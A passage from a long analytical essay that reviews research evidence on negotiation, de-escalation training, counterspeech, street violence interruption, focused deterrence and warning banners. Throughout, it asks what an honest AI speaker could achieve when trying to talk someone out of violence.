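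2. Empathy: she shows that she understands why he is desperate, without agreeing that he may hold his daughter.
3. Rapport: he starts to treat her as someone worth talking to.
4. Influence: only now does she suggest something, perhaps that he put the knife in another room.
5. Change of behaviour: he does it, and she works towards getting both of them out of the house.

*Crisis/Hostage Negotiation* (Vecchi and colleagues, 2005) explains the steps by arguing that most hostage-takers are people whose ways of coping have failed, so the negotiator's main job is to restore their ability to cope. (Whether rapport built for this purpose is manipulative depends largely on whether it takes the place of giving reasons.) In the strict version of the model, negotiators cannot skip a step. CREST's *Traditional Crisis Negotiation Models* reports that experienced negotiators find the model a good starting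 point but have sometimes influenced people much sooner.

Time matters because strong emotion interferes with reasoning. Amy Rose Grubb (2023), in *Effective Police Negotiation*, cites experiments in which anxious people chose an option without considering the alternatives and examined persuasive arguments less thoroughly. If the father is in that state, he may dismiss a good reason to come out when he hears it at midnight but accept it at three. However, anxious experimental subjects are very different from a man with a knife, so the findings may not apply to him, and Grubb concedes that nobody has validated a model of effective negotiation.

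Michaud, St-Yves and Guay (2008) found in *Predictive Modeling in Hostage and Barricade Incidents* that waiting does not always help the police. As time passes, the father might drink or run out of people he wants to speak to.

### What the success rates count

Writers on negotiation often quote very high success rates. *Hostage Situations and Domestic Violence* repeats a range of 80 to 95 per cent from a 2001 textbook. Miller, writing on psychology in hostage negotiation, gives a rate of 95 per cent, counting a crisis as a success if it ends without fatalities.

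Most of the people negotiators talk to aren't attacking anybody else. In Scotland, 59 per cent of the incidents negotiators attended between 2005 and 2008 involved a threat to the person's own life through self-harm, according to figures Grubb collects. A 2003 American estimate was that 90 per cent of critical incidents involved no hostage. We can learn little about how to stop an attacker from negotiations with a suicidal person who is alone.

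As with the guard's angry ex-employees, this mix of cases could hide a poor record with the hardest ones. If nobody died in the nine-tenths of incidents without a hostage, and half of all hostage-takings ended in a death, the overall rate would still be 95 per cent. Nothing suggests that the record is that bad, but the overall rate isn't enough to rule it out.

The FBI's Hostage and Barricade Database System (HOBAS) is one of the largest collections of hostage and barricade cases. *Situational Predictors of Negotiation and Violence in Hostage and Barricade Incidents* (Neller and Healy, 2021) analysed 7,216 incidents from 35 years of HOBAS data. It examined whether each incident ended in negotiation or surrender, and whether there was violence after it began. An incident can have both outcomes. If a man shoots his wife an hour into a siege and surrenders at dawn, the incident ended in surrender,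 but talking did not prevent the shooting.

Police forces report to HOBAS voluntarily, and Neller and Healy expect it to contain many gaps and coding errors. More seriously, it covers only incidents in which someone negotiated. It leaves out a gunman who shoots until the police kill him, and one who hangs up on everybody if the police storm the building before a negotiator arrives. Talking would be least likely to work on these people, so a success rate from HOBAS would be too high for attackers in general.

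Use-of-force reports have the opposite bias. They leave out encounters that officers resolved without force, so they can make de-escalation look ineffective. In *Reassessing Police De-Escalation Training*, Engel and Cherkauskas (2026) write that Oklahoma City supervisors reported some form of de-escalation in nearly 90 per cent of more than 1,300 incidents in which officers used force.

### With armed police outside

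Negotiators rarely rely on talk alone, which is a harder problem that even a perfect database would not solve. Miller's 95 per cent figure is for containment and negotiation together. Containment means that police, usually armed, have surrounded the building and nobody can leave without their consent.

A cordon cuts the attacker's chance of success (p in the earlier model) to almost nothing before negotiation begins. He can now surrender or die or be captured in a gunfight he will lose. Even if the negotiator never mentions the rifles, the attacker can see them from the window. If he surrenders, she may have changed his mind, or she may only have helped him do safely what the cordon had already made the sensible choice. Both are useful, but only the first would be evidence that words can stop an attacker who is free to carry on.

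Comparing negotiation with armed assault doesn't show whether talking stops violence either. Police often storm a building because talks have failed or the hostage-taker has begun to kill, so assaults are used in the worst cases.

Comparing sieges that differ mainly in how the police talked would be more informative. *Predictors of Successful Resolutions and Avoidance of Harms in Crisis Negotiations* (2025), by Steve Pace, Stephen Benning, Logan Kennedy and Jade Laughlin, comes closest to this, using HOBAS cases from 1982 to 2023. According to a summary by the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, negotiations succeeded more often when a trained negotiator made the first contact, and less often when police used a bullhorn. Violence was more likely when the incident commander routinely trained with SWAT, the heavily armed tactical unit.

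These results suggest that how people talk makes some difference even with a cordon in place. But they are correlations, since nobody has randomly assigned sieges to good and bad negotiators. Police may use a bullhorn because a man won't answer his phone, and a city with more dangerous sieges has more reason to train its commanders with SWAT.

The hospital's guard has no cordon around the extortionist. Nobody has found his flat, and he can end the conversation by closing a window on his screen.

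### Planned and ideological attacks

The stairway suits people who didn't plan the incident they are in. *Captive-taking incidents in the context of domestic violence*, which also draws on HOBAS, found that these incidents tend to be unplanned. A man who has taken his wife captive after a quarrel probably has no demand the police could meet and no idea how to end the siege, so calming him down removes much of what was driving him.

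Dolnik (2003) argues that the elements of crisis negotiation that have worked so well in barricade sieges don't apply to kidnappings. One likely reason is that the police don't know where the hostage is, so they can't surround the place, and delay may help the kidnapper more than it helps them. A kidnapper who has planned ahead, for example by renting a house and buying a second phone, may also be quite calm already, so there is no crisis for active listening to relieve.

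Results for the two groups are hard to compare because organised ideological sieges are rare where negotiators keep the best records. New York's negotiators have the longest record of any American team. Louden (2019) estimates that they have responded to more than 2,000 events, but says that the city has had no actual terrorist hostage-taking. The closest were sieges inside three foreign missions to the United Nations, so the record provides little evidence of how well the method works on people who planned a siege for a cause.

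Force has a poor record too. Kocak (2007), in *Probability of Hostage Fatality in Hostage-Taking Terrorism*, estimated that hostages held by terrorists have a 31 per cent chance of dying when the authorities start a shootout. Negotiation may therefore be worth trying even with a small chance of success, especially if it gives the authorities time to prepare an assault. But the danger of using force doesn't show that determined attackers can be persuaded to stop.

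### Trials of de-escalation training

Patrol officers meet far more angry people than negotiators do, so researchers can run trials with them, though such trials are recent. In 2020 Robin Engel and colleagues reviewed 64 evaluations of de-escalation training, mostly from nursing and psychiatry, and found none from policing.

Engel's group also ran its own trial in Louisville, Kentucky, of a course called ICAT (Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics). CrimeSolutions' *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training* describes how the researchers sorted the city's nine patrol divisions into three groups and randomly chose the order in which the groups would take the course during 2019. Until its turn came, each group served as a comparison for those that had already trained. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, suits police departments that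 require everyone to take the course eventually.

After training, officers used force on about 28 per cent fewer people. Injuries to members of the public fell by 26 per cent and injuries to officers by 36 per cent. Louisville officers had used force on 458 people in 2018, so a 28 per cent fall would spare about 130 people a year.

Other police trials have had mixed results. This table uses figures that Engel and Cherkauskas compiled.

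| City and course | Officers | People subjected to force, or force incidents | Injuries to the public | Injuries to officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisville, ICAT | 1,049 | Down 28% | Down 26% | Down 36% |
| Indianapolis, shortened ICAT | 1,563 | Down 20% | Down 25% | No clear change |
| Chicago, Situational Decision-making | 2,070 | Down 23% | Not measured | Down 48%, counted by days off |
| Tempe, PATROL | 216, about half trained | No clear overall change | Down 58% | No clear change |
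| Virginia Beach, Basic Skills of Influence | 294 | No clear change | Not measured | Not measured |
| Fayetteville and Tucson, T3 | 451 | No clear change | Not measured | Not measured |
| Cincinnati, course based on ICAT | 893 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Camden County, ICAT | 432 | Down 40% against other forces | Not measured | Not measured |

The Cincinnati and Camden studies were not randomised, and an analysis of individual Camden officers found no significant effect on serious force. Engel co-wrote the review and helped run the trials in Louisville, Indianapolis and Cincinnati, so independent replications of ICAT would be welcome, although her group did report the null result from Cincinnati. Tactical Science's *Training Changed. Force Dropped. No Added Risk to Officers* reports that a 2025 stepped-wedge trial in England by Sanders, Bancroft and colleagues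 also found that force fell after new training.

The Indianapolis training may have reduced force by less than it appears. Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training*, report that arrests fell by 15.3 per cent after the course. Arrests often lead to force, so fewer arrests would mean less force even if officers behaved as before. Allowing for this, the researchers estimate that the training reduced force by between 5.0 and 19.6 per cent. The lower figure may understate the effect, since officers who have learned to slow down might also make fewer arrests.

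A trial in Virginia Beach is the best test of whether the talking itself matters. In *Police de-escalation training and its effects on communication*, McLean, Bussey and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned officers to training and then scored their body-camera footage. Trained officers communicated better, but they used force just as often. Nix, one of the researchers, points out in *Does De-Escalation Training Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?* that force is rare and depends on much besides communication. With only 294 officers, the trial could also have missed a modest drop in the use of force.

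CNA's *The Design, Delivery, and Evaluation of Police De-escalation Training* (2024) reports that trained officers in Tempe used more de-escalation and were more likely to leave members of the public satisfied, but the trial found no overall reduction in the use of force.

The courses that did reduce force teach more than talking. ICAT teaches officers to pause, keep their distance and work as a team, and the Chicago course trains them to question their first impression of an ambiguous situation. An officer who stands five metres further back may not need to shoot a man with a knife, even if the man is just as angry and isn't listening.

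The main weakness of these trials as evidence about stopping attackers is that they mostly measure what the officers did. Less force could mean that people calmed down, or that officers became more patient with people who didn't. Injuries to officers are the closest measure of the other person's violence in the data, though officers also get hurt in struggles they start. Those injuries fell in Louisville and Chicago and didn't clearly change in Indianapolis, Tempe or Cincinnati. The people involved also weren't typical attackers, since ICAT is for encounters between armed officers and people who are behaving erratically and don't have a gun.

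### What hospitals have found

Hospital studies come closer to testing whether talking works, because nurses usually have no weapons and the studies often count what patients do. *Preventing Violence against Healthcare Workers in Hospital Settings* reviewed twelve studies that counted violent incidents. Incidents fell by 23 to 91.6 per cent in ten of the studies and did not change significantly in the other two.

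That can't all be credited to talking, because the programmes combined de-escalation with risk checklists, reporting systems and violence-prevention plans. In one of the ten studies, patients attacked each other less but attacked staff as often as before. A hospital is also likely to start such a programme after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably be better even without the programme.

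Most guidelines for aggressive patients on acute psychiatric wards recommend trying de-escalation first, but *Effectiveness of De-Escalation in Reducing Aggression and Coercion in Acute Psychiatric Units* (Celofiga, Kores Plesnicar and colleagues, 2022) describes the evidence for it as inconsistent. Even strong evidence from wards would apply better to the porter than to the extortionist, because a patient who hits a nurse may be frightened, confused or in pain, and usually hasn't spent weeks preparing to do it.

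### Antoinette Tuff

One well-documented case involves an unarmed person and a gunman who came prepared. On 20 August 2013, Michael Brandon Hill, aged 20, walked into a primary school in DeKalb County, Georgia, with an AK-47-style rifle and nearly 500 rounds. Antoinette Tuff, the school's bookkeeper, was in the front office. She was on the phone to the emergency services for nearly 25 minutes, and the police released the recording.

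At first she passed on his messages. New Hampshire Public Radio's *911 Call Captures School Employee Talking Down Gunman* (2013) transcribes part of the call, in which she told the dispatcher that he would start shooting unless the police backed off. When he went outside and fired, she asked whether she could run, but she stayed. He told her that he had nothing to live for and wasn't mentally stable, according to Talking Points Memo's *In Extraordinary 911 Call, Employee Talks Down Georgia Elementary Gunman*.

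Then she told him that her marriage had ended after 33 years and that she, too, had been through a tragedy, as GBH's *School Clerk In Georgia Persuaded Gunman To Lay Down Weapons* (2013) recounts. She told him she loved him. Finally she asked him to put down his weapons, empty his pockets and lie on the floor, and she told the police he was surrendering. He had fired six shots, but nobody was hurt.

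Tuff's conversation roughly followed the stairway, starting with listening and sympathy and ending with a specific request. Hill seems to have needed a reason to care about next week, like the grieving father who wants to destroy the surgeon's records. Tuff offered herself as evidence that someone can lose what seems like everything and still have a life worth going back to.

The case proves that talking can stop a man who brings a rifle and 500 rounds to a school, though many people would have said he was beyond persuasion. It can't show how often this happens, because journalists celebrate the bookkeeper who succeeds, while one who says the same things and dies may leave no recording. It also doesn't test words alone. Wirth's *DeKalb Police Release 911 Audio of McNair School Shooting* reports that Hill had exchanged fire with police, so he knew that armed officers were outside.

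It's also unclear how determined he was. He had prepared, and he carried on after the police arrived. But he spent much of the time talking to a woman he could have shot, which suggests he hadn't decided what he wanted to do. Perhaps he had come to die but hoped someone would give him a reason not to.

An honest AI couldn't have said what Tuff said, because it has never been married and can't be sure it loves anyone. It could have listened as patiently and told him about other people who had recovered from similar despair. No one knows whether that would have moved him as much.

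### AI as assistant and practice partner

Some researchers have used language models to help human negotiators prepare. *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (2024) concerns aid workers who negotiate with hostile parties for access to people in conflict zones. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 material from two real, anonymised cases and had it fill in the templates that negotiators use to analyse a dispute. Its summaries were comparable to experts' summaries.

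Negotiators still worried that the companies running the models might not keep case details confidential, and that automated analysis would miss the emotional, human side of a negotiation. The second worry may be less serious for a tool that only sorts documents than for one that advises a negotiator on what to say next.

In *Rehearsal* (2023), GPT-4 plays the other person in a conflict so that the user can practice different replies. The system uses a training framework called Interests, Rights, Power, which separates replies that address each side's needs from those that appeal to rules or make threats. One of its example replies reassures an employee who wants a promotion, so the conflicts can be much milder than a siege.

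A practice partner like this could be useful to police, who have too few actors for everyone to practise every week. But a simulated gunman surrenders when the model predicts he would. If the designers base him on the same theory they teach, he will tend to surrender to trainees who follow it, whether or not a real gunman would. The designers could test for this by giving the model the first half of real siege recordings, including sieges that ended badly, and checking how often its gunman does what the real one did.

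Neither project had a model talk with someone who was threatening violence. Such a trial would be hard to justify as a first step, because a mistake could kill someone. It would be safer to start by having the model listen to a live negotiation and write down what it would have said, without showing the negotiator. Experienced negotiators could then compare its suggestions with what their colleague did, though they still wouldn't know how the person making the threats would have responded to those suggestions.

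## Do counter-messages and outreach prevent planned violence?

Negotiators usually arrive after an attack has begun, but people who plan violence may take weeks or months, which gives others time to reach them first. Suppose a young man watches videos claiming that a minority is about to take over his town and that only violence will stop them. Before he acts, he might see a film that counters the videos, click on an advert that leads to one, get a reply from a stranger after posting abuse, or talk to an outreach worker who knows his uncle. Researchers have tested all of these methods, but seldom on people like him, and often without measuring violence.

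### Films and stories that answer propaganda

Propaganda for violence often tells a story in which an enemy threatens the group and only an attack can save it. A counter-narrative is a message that challenges this reasoning. It might show members of the supposed enemy behaving in ways the story rules out, or give another account of the same events. It might also "inoculate" people by warning them that a misleading argument is coming and rebutting it in advance. If the young man stops believing that violence would save his town, he has less reason to attack.

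Carthy, Doody and colleagues (2020), in *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation*, looked for every study that compared a counter-narrative with something else and found 19, including 12 randomised trials. Overall, the messages had a small effect on what they call risk factors for violent radicalisation. People became less likely to see the other group as dangerous and less hostile to it, but their implicit bias didn't clearly change.

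Fourteen of the 19 studies were done in universities or high schools, and many dealt with fairly ordinary prejudice. In one, American students watched a news clip about Muslims volunteering at Christmas. In another, people watched *Budrus*, a film that challenges the belief that Palestinian resistance is violent, while a comparison group watched a film about global warming. Thinking slightly better of Muslims after a news clip is very different from dropping a plan to attack a mosque.

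Only three studies measured anything the review counts as intent to act violently, and their results were discouraging. The measures were also indirect. One study measured whether students would support American military action in Muslim countries, and the other two measured agreement with extremist statements. Students can support a war without intending to hurt anyone themselves, and someone preparing an attack has good reason to lie on a questionnaire.

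The review found that exemplars, alternative accounts and inoculation reduced the risk factors, but that "persuasion" had no significant effect. This is weak evidence against honest argument, because the studies labelled "persuasion" mostly used video games and stories designed to make the audience identify with a character. Inoculation is much closer to giving reasons, and it did better, though only one study tested it.

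*Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme* describes the finding on violent intent as inconclusive because few good studies have measured it. Counter-narratives may well make some prejudiced people less hostile, but the review contains no case of one stopping someone preparing an attack.

### Adverts for people who search for extremist material

A film meant to counter extremist propaganda can only work if the people it is meant for see it. The Redirect Method tries to reach them through search advertising. When someone searches for extremist material, an advert appears with the results and links to videos that undermine the propaganda. This audience is more relevant than one found at a university, but it also includes journalists, students and curious people.

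In an eight-week pilot, the adverts drew more than 320,000 people, who watched up to 500,000 minutes of video, or at most about a minute and a half each on average (RSIS, 2016). Axios' *‘Redirecting' extremists away from radical content* (2018) reported that a later campaign by the company Moonshot "worked on" 1,300 people out of 56,000 attempts, and called this 20 per cent more effective than the average advert on Google search. Since the comparison is with ordinary adverts, "worked" presumably means that people clicked.

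A description of the method published by the European Commission (2023) lists its usual measures, which include how often an advert appears, how many people click, how long they watch and how quickly they leave the site. These can show whether an advert reaches people and holds their attention. They don't show whether a video changes what a viewer believes, or whether the change is large enough to make him give up a planned attack, and preventing an attack this way requires both.

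The Washington Institute describes an American campaign whose adverts appeared more than 200,000 times. People who had searched for white supremacist material watched 5,509 minutes of opposing video, and those who had searched for Islamist material watched 534. The researchers didn't know what happened to the viewers afterwards. Some may have been "hate watching", and the totals count their minutes the same as those of any viewers who changed their minds.

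Attackers are also too rare to have much effect on total clicks and minutes. Suppose one in 10,000 people in the pilot, 32 in all, were planning an attack. If all 32 gave up, the organisers might have prevented dozens of deaths, but the totals would be almost the same as if none of them had. A high click rate could even be a bad sign if people click because they mistake the advert for propaganda. An advert designed to cause that mistake would be deceptive, so an honest campaign might have to accept fewer clicks.

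Click rates can also understate a message's effect. Google shows a notice to people who search for child sexual abuse material. Insoll, Wortley and colleagues (2026) compared an older version about reporting such material with a new one about consequences and therapy. Only 0.73 per cent of people clicked, but the new version reduced further such searches in the same session by 3.8 percentage points compared with the old one. Many people probably read the notice and stopped searching without clicking.

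Redirect campaigns could at least count later searches in the same way. Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* (2019) summarises a RAND report that argued evaluators should look for changes in belief and behaviour. Until they do, the Redirect Method is a promising way to find an audience, but its effect on violence is unknown.

### Replying to people who post abuse

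Counterspeech means answering hateful posts rather than removing them. It can give the poster a reason to stop, or show him that other people disapprove. In the best-known field experiments, people rather than AI systems wrote the replies.

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, studied 242 white men who had aimed a racist slur at someone on Twitter. He sent nothing to 51 of them, who served as a control group. The others got a reply, from an account he controlled, reminding them that such language hurts real people. The account seemed to belong to a white man or a black man, and had either at most ten followers or at least 500.

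Only the white man with many followers clearly made a difference. In the first week, the men he replied to used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group. Over a month, they used it 0.11 fewer times a day. Munger estimates that this added up to 186 fewer uses among 50 men. By two months, the effect was no longer detectable. Among men who showed their real name or face, replies from the black man with few followers increased the use of the slur.

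An honest AI couldn't copy the version that worked, because the white man who seemed to send the message didn't exist. He was a cartoon with an invented name, and Munger had bought his followers. The message itself was true, but it worked only when it seemed to come from him.

Other researchers kept the speaker the same and changed the message. Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, randomly assigned 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic or racist messages to one of these groups:

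- **Empathy:** a reply saying, for example, that such language really hurts African Americans.
- **Warning:** a reminder that friends and family could see the post.
- **Humour:** a picture of an animal with a caption asking the user to stop tweeting.
- **Control:** no reply.

People who got the empathy message were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original post than people in the control group (0.21 standard deviations). Over the next four weeks, they also sent an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic posts (0.10 standard deviations). Neither humour nor the warning had a consistent effect.

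Even the empathy result is fragile. After the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes, none of the individual effects was statistically significant by the usual standard, though the effect on deletion came very close. People who received the empathy message also sent about 92 fewer posts overall, and the hateful share of their posts didn't clearly fall, so some of them may just have spent less time on Twitter.

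The same group ran a larger trial with replies to 2,102 xenophobic posts. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8.7 per cent of people who got a reply encouraging them to see things from a minority's point of view deleted their post, compared with 5.1 per cent of the control group. The replies didn't significantly reduce later hate speech. Of the 418 answers to the replies, 13 were apologetic and 180 repeated the abuse or attacked the account that had replied.

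The replies may also have influenced bystanders. Hateful posts in the control group got about two likes on average, while those that received a perspective-taking reply got about 0.9. Part of this difference comes from deletion, since deleted posts can't get more likes. But other users may have been less willing to support the poster after seeing a calm objection.

*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* examined more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter. The least hate followed when people stated their opinion plainly and without insults, which is somewhat encouraging for a speaker who may not manipulate anyone. But the study didn't assign replies at random, and people may be more likely to answer calmly when a discussion is already fairly calm.

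These experiments observed what real abusers did, which is better than asking students what they think, but they measured posts rather than violence. If the young man deletes a post about attacking his neighbours, he may have had second thoughts, or he may have realised that the police could read it.

### Outreach workers who mediate disputes

Street mediation is the method closest to unarmed persuasion of people who might really shoot. The best-known model, Cure Violence, began in Chicago as CeaseFire. It employs "violence interrupters", whom people at risk are likely to respect, often because they come from the same neighbourhoods. If two men quarrel over a debt and one goes to get a gun, an interrupter might talk him out of it, call his grandmother, keep the men apart or negotiate a truce. *Street Outreach Conflict Mediation Strategies* (Maguire, Telep and colleagues, 2025) explains that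 these programmes typically exclude the police. Many also offer jobs, mentoring or treatment, so evaluating them doesn't measure the effect of talking alone.

Violence was falling across Chicago during the period covered by the early CeaseFire evaluation, so a drop in the programme's neighbourhoods was not enough to show that it worked. The evaluation measured violence in three ways in each of seven neighbourhoods, and 17 of the 21 results showed a significant fall. In similar neighbourhoods without the programme, 19 of 21 results fell significantly, and 11 of those falls were larger than the ones in the CeaseFire areas. A more careful analysis attributed reductions to the programme in 9 of the 21 results.

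Maguire and a co-author had earlier evaluated a similar programme in Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago. They estimated that, despite serious administrative problems, the programme reduced violent incidents by 44.9 per cent relative to a comparison area after two years.

Baltimore's version, Safe Streets, has a much less consistent record. Buggs, Webster and Crifasi's *Using synthetic control methodology to estimate effects of a Cure Violence intervention* compared each of seven sites with a weighted mix of other Baltimore neighbourhoods with similar trends in violence before the programme began. In Cherry Hill, homicides were 21 per cent lower than this comparison predicted, but non-fatal shootings were 11 per cent higher. In Madison-Eastend, homicides were 69 per cent higher and non-fatal shootings 153 per cent higher. In McElderry Park, homicides were 62 per cent lower over the first three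 years but only 24 per cent lower over seven.

To find out how much of this could be due to chance, the researchers pretended that each neighbourhood without the programme had received it, and calculated the apparent effect there. No Safe Streets site had a reduction in homicides or shootings outside the range of these placebo results, but three sites had an increase outside it. One of the three, Mondawmin, was at the centre of the unrest that followed Freddie Gray's death in police custody in 2015, so the programme may not have caused the increase there.

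Later estimates are more favourable. With data up to July 2022, homicides at the five longest-running sites were 22 per cent lower than forecast without Safe Streets, and 32 per cent lower in each site's first four years. The Baltimore Banner reported that planned fieldwork, which might have helped explain the differences between sites, didn't go ahead. *Impacts of Safe Streets, a community violence intervention, on youth violence* (2026) estimates that the programme reduced homicides by 42 per cent and non-fatal shootings by 21 per cent among people aged 15 to 24. Neither result was statistically significant, and youth homicides are so rare in a single neighbourhood that even a large fall can be due to chance.

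Reviewers describe the wider record differently depending on what they count. *A Systematic Review on the Effectiveness of the Cure Violence Approach* (2025), which drew partly on the organisation's own files, found a reduction in 69 per cent of 83 results, but a statistically significant reduction in only 33 per cent. *Adapting Cure Violence for Southwest Philadelphia* cites a less favourable count of 20 studies, of which five found the programme effective, ten had mixed results, and five found no effect or an increase in violence.

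A preliminary meta-analysis by Maguire and colleagues combined 20 studies of street mediation from ten cities. It found a small but significant reduction in violent offences overall and a significant reduction in non-fatal shootings, but no significant effect on homicides. The researchers point out that homicides may be too rare for such studies to detect a change. That seems reasonable, but another possible explanation is that mediation prevents only shootings by less determined attackers.

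Some evidence hints that outreach works less well against planned violence. *Community-Based Efforts to Reduce Violence* reports that outreach staff in Baltimore and Chicago had difficulty mediating disputes over large sums of money. This fits the earlier model, in which words are less likely to stop someone who expects a large gain. Buggs and colleagues also cite a Baltimore study in which neighbourhoods without a fall in homicides had more mediations over weapons and retaliation. People seeking revenge have probably thought about it for longer than people who have just been insulted.

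Interrupters probably prevent some shootings, and the evidence for them is stronger than for any other method here that works without threats. But success in one neighbourhood doesn't reliably predict success in another, and none of the studies shows how many of the prevented shootings were planned.

### Adding a threat

Focused deterrence also offers help to people at high risk of violence, but combines it with a threat. Police identify the groups behind most shootings and bring members to a meeting, often known as a call-in. Local people tell them the violence has to stop, agencies offer services such as drug treatment and help finding work, and the police say what they will do if the shooting continues. If someone then shoots, the police carry out the threat and try to make sure other groups hear about it.

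Focused deterrence has a stronger record than street mediation. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (2021) reviewed 24 evaluations, none of them randomised. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026) reviewed 50, including nine randomised trials. Across all the evaluations in the 2026 review, crime was 23 per cent lower with the programme than in the comparison groups. In the randomised trials, it was 16 per cent lower. Programmes aimed at gun violence by gangs and similar groups had the largest effects.

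The trials test focused deterrence as a whole package, so they don't show whether the threat makes the difference. Both methods use respected local people and offers of help, but focused deterrence adds actual arrests and much closer police attention as well as the threat. Cities that can organise it may also run other programmes better. Braga and colleagues say that researchers still need to clarify how focused deterrence works. The help might matter more than the threat, or the threat might get people to accept the help.

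A city could test this by inviting some groups to the full meeting and others to the same meeting without the threat. Until someone does, the comparison gives some reason to doubt that honest appeals and offers of help are enough for people already involved in shootings. It doesn't show that they are useless, because the interrupters have had some effect.

A speaker who may not threaten anyone can still use some of this. An outreach worker who has no say in police actions can truthfully warn a group member about them. He might be more believable than the police because he has nothing to gain from exaggerating, but he would lose that advantage if the group thought he worked for the police.

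### Helping people leave violent groups

Exit programmes work with people who already belong to a violent group. They may offer counselling, housing, help finding work or protection from former friends. This support makes a life without violence more attractive.

Many participants approach a programme because they already have doubts, perhaps after a friend has died or a new child has made prison seem worse. Others join in prison, where taking part may improve their chances of early release. Neither group is a fair sample, because the programme's results leave out members who never make contact, and those members are the most likely to be determined.

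A programme's success rate is hard to interpret when its participants volunteer. Suppose a group has 100 members, and 20 volunteer for a programme that helps people leave. Without help, two of the 20 and 40 of the other 80 would commit another violent offence. Even if the programme does nothing, an evaluation will find that 10 per cent of participants reoffend, compared with 50 per cent of the members who stayed.

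The rate also depends on what counts as reoffending. Counting new arrests or convictions misses undiscovered plots and people who rejoin the group without breaking the law. It may also include crimes such as shoplifting, which are weak evidence of a return to political violence. A short follow-up makes the programme look more effective, and so does close police supervision after release, because some people may behave well only while officers are watching them.

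Evaluations can also overstate a programme's effect if they count only the people who finish it. *Gun Violence Exposure and the Perceived Need to Carry a Firearm* describes an evaluation of a Chicago outreach programme in which people who completed it were 73 per cent less likely to be arrested for a violent crime. Finishing may have helped them, but people who keep attending for months are also likely to be those whose lives were already becoming more stable, so the results should include the arrests of people who drop out.

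A programme with more volunteers than places can choose among them by lottery, then follow those admitted and those turned away for several years. This would show whether the programme helps people who want to leave, but not whether anyone can persuade a committed member to want to, though the hospital extortionist's junior partner might be a very good candidate for such persuasion.

### How close the measures come to violence

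This table ranks the methods by how close their usual measures come to actual violence by determined people, starting with the closest.

| Method | What evaluators mostly count | Among whom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused deterrence | Crime, including gun violence | Gangs, drug markets and high-risk offenders | 23% lower, or 16% in randomised trials |
| Violence interrupters | Shootings and homicides | Everyone in a neighbourhood | Fewer shootings overall, no clear change in homicides, large differences between sites |
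| Exit programmes | New arrests or convictions | Members willing to take part | Hard to separate from the choice to join |
| Human counterspeech | Deleted posts and later posts | People who post racist abuse | Small effects, which faded within two months in one trial |
| Counter-narratives | Attitudes, and rarely intent | Mostly students | Small effect on attitudes, none shown on intent |
| Redirect Method | Clicks and viewing time | People who search for extremist material | Effect on behaviour unknown |

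The evidence for counterspeech ranks above that for counter-narratives because it measures whether real abusers deleted their posts, while the evidence for counter-narratives relies on students' questionnaire answers, which may be unrelated to how they behave. The evidence for the Redirect Method ranks last, even though its audience is the most relevant of the three, because clicks show little about what people do next.

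Even the top two methods may owe much of their success to people who were not very determined. A gang member who puts his gun away after one meeting gave way at the first objection, as the Düsseldorf extortionists did. Outreach workers could learn more by recording whether each person they talked down had already got a weapon, chosen a victim or come back after an earlier mediation, and checking whether that person was later involved in a shooting.

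## Do warnings deter people who attack or offend online?

Outreach workers lose track of most of the people they talk to. Online, a computer can show a warning to some visitors and not others, then record what each does next. Researchers have tested warnings this way on people who break into computers, and police have tried them on young people looking to buy cheap online attacks.

### Warning banners on decoy computers

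Many organisations show everyone who logs in a notice that unauthorised use is a crime. Roberts (2014) explains in *Warning computer hackers shortens their intrusion* that national guidelines recommended such notices although little research supported them.

Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) tested warning notices in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*. They connected decoy computers (honeypots) to an American university's network and waited for intruders to guess a password. They randomly assigned each computer to show a warning or not, and intruders could keep coming back for 30 days. Vetterl (2020), who later repeated the experiment in *Honeypots in the age of universal attacks and the Internet of Things*, reproduces the warning, a dense paragraph of legal English. It said that the university monitored the system and might give evidence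 of crime to the police, and that intruders faced "criminal and civil penalties".

The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502. The banner shortened intruders' visits, but it didn't make them leave at once, and they came back just as often. In the first experiment, first visits ended at more than twice the rate when the computer showed a warning. In the second, the effect on repeated visits was weaker on computers with fast connections. The earlier decision model would predict this if intruders value fast computers more.

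Intruders may do just as much damage in a shorter visit. *Empirical Studies Based on Honeypots for Characterizing Attackers Behavior* (Sobesto, 2015) found that the more skilled intruders on the same university's decoys tended to paste in commands they had prepared. An intruder who does this can install a program and leave within seconds.

Later trials therefore looked at what intruders did. START's *A Surveillance Banner on Compromised Computer Systems Reduces Hackers’ Active Engagement* (2015) summarises a trial by Theodore Wilson, Maimon and colleagues that covered 660 computers and 2,942 intrusions. Their banner was much shorter: "This system is under continuous surveillance. All user activity is being monitored and recorded."

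The number of intrusions again hardly changed, at about 4.5 per computer with or without the banner. But among intruders who stayed at least 50 seconds on their first visit, those who saw the banner were 8 per cent less likely to type any commands. Among those who had typed nothing the first time, 38 per cent typed something on the second visit if they saw the banner, compared with 47 per cent if they didn't. The banner didn't deter those who had already typed commands, as 67 per cent of them did so again on the second visit with the banner and 63 per cent without it.

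These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised trial usually provides, because they include only the intruders who stayed for 50 seconds. If the banner changed who stayed that long, the groups with and without the banner were no longer alike, and that might explain the difference in what they typed.

*Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* (Testa, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) compared intruders who had an ordinary user's rights with those who had an administrator's rights, and so controlled the whole computer. According to *David Maimon*, a summary of the study by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, the warning banner had no significant effect overall on whether intruders looked around the system or changed who could use its files. It did reduce commands from intruders with an ordinary user's rights, but not from those with an administrator's rights.

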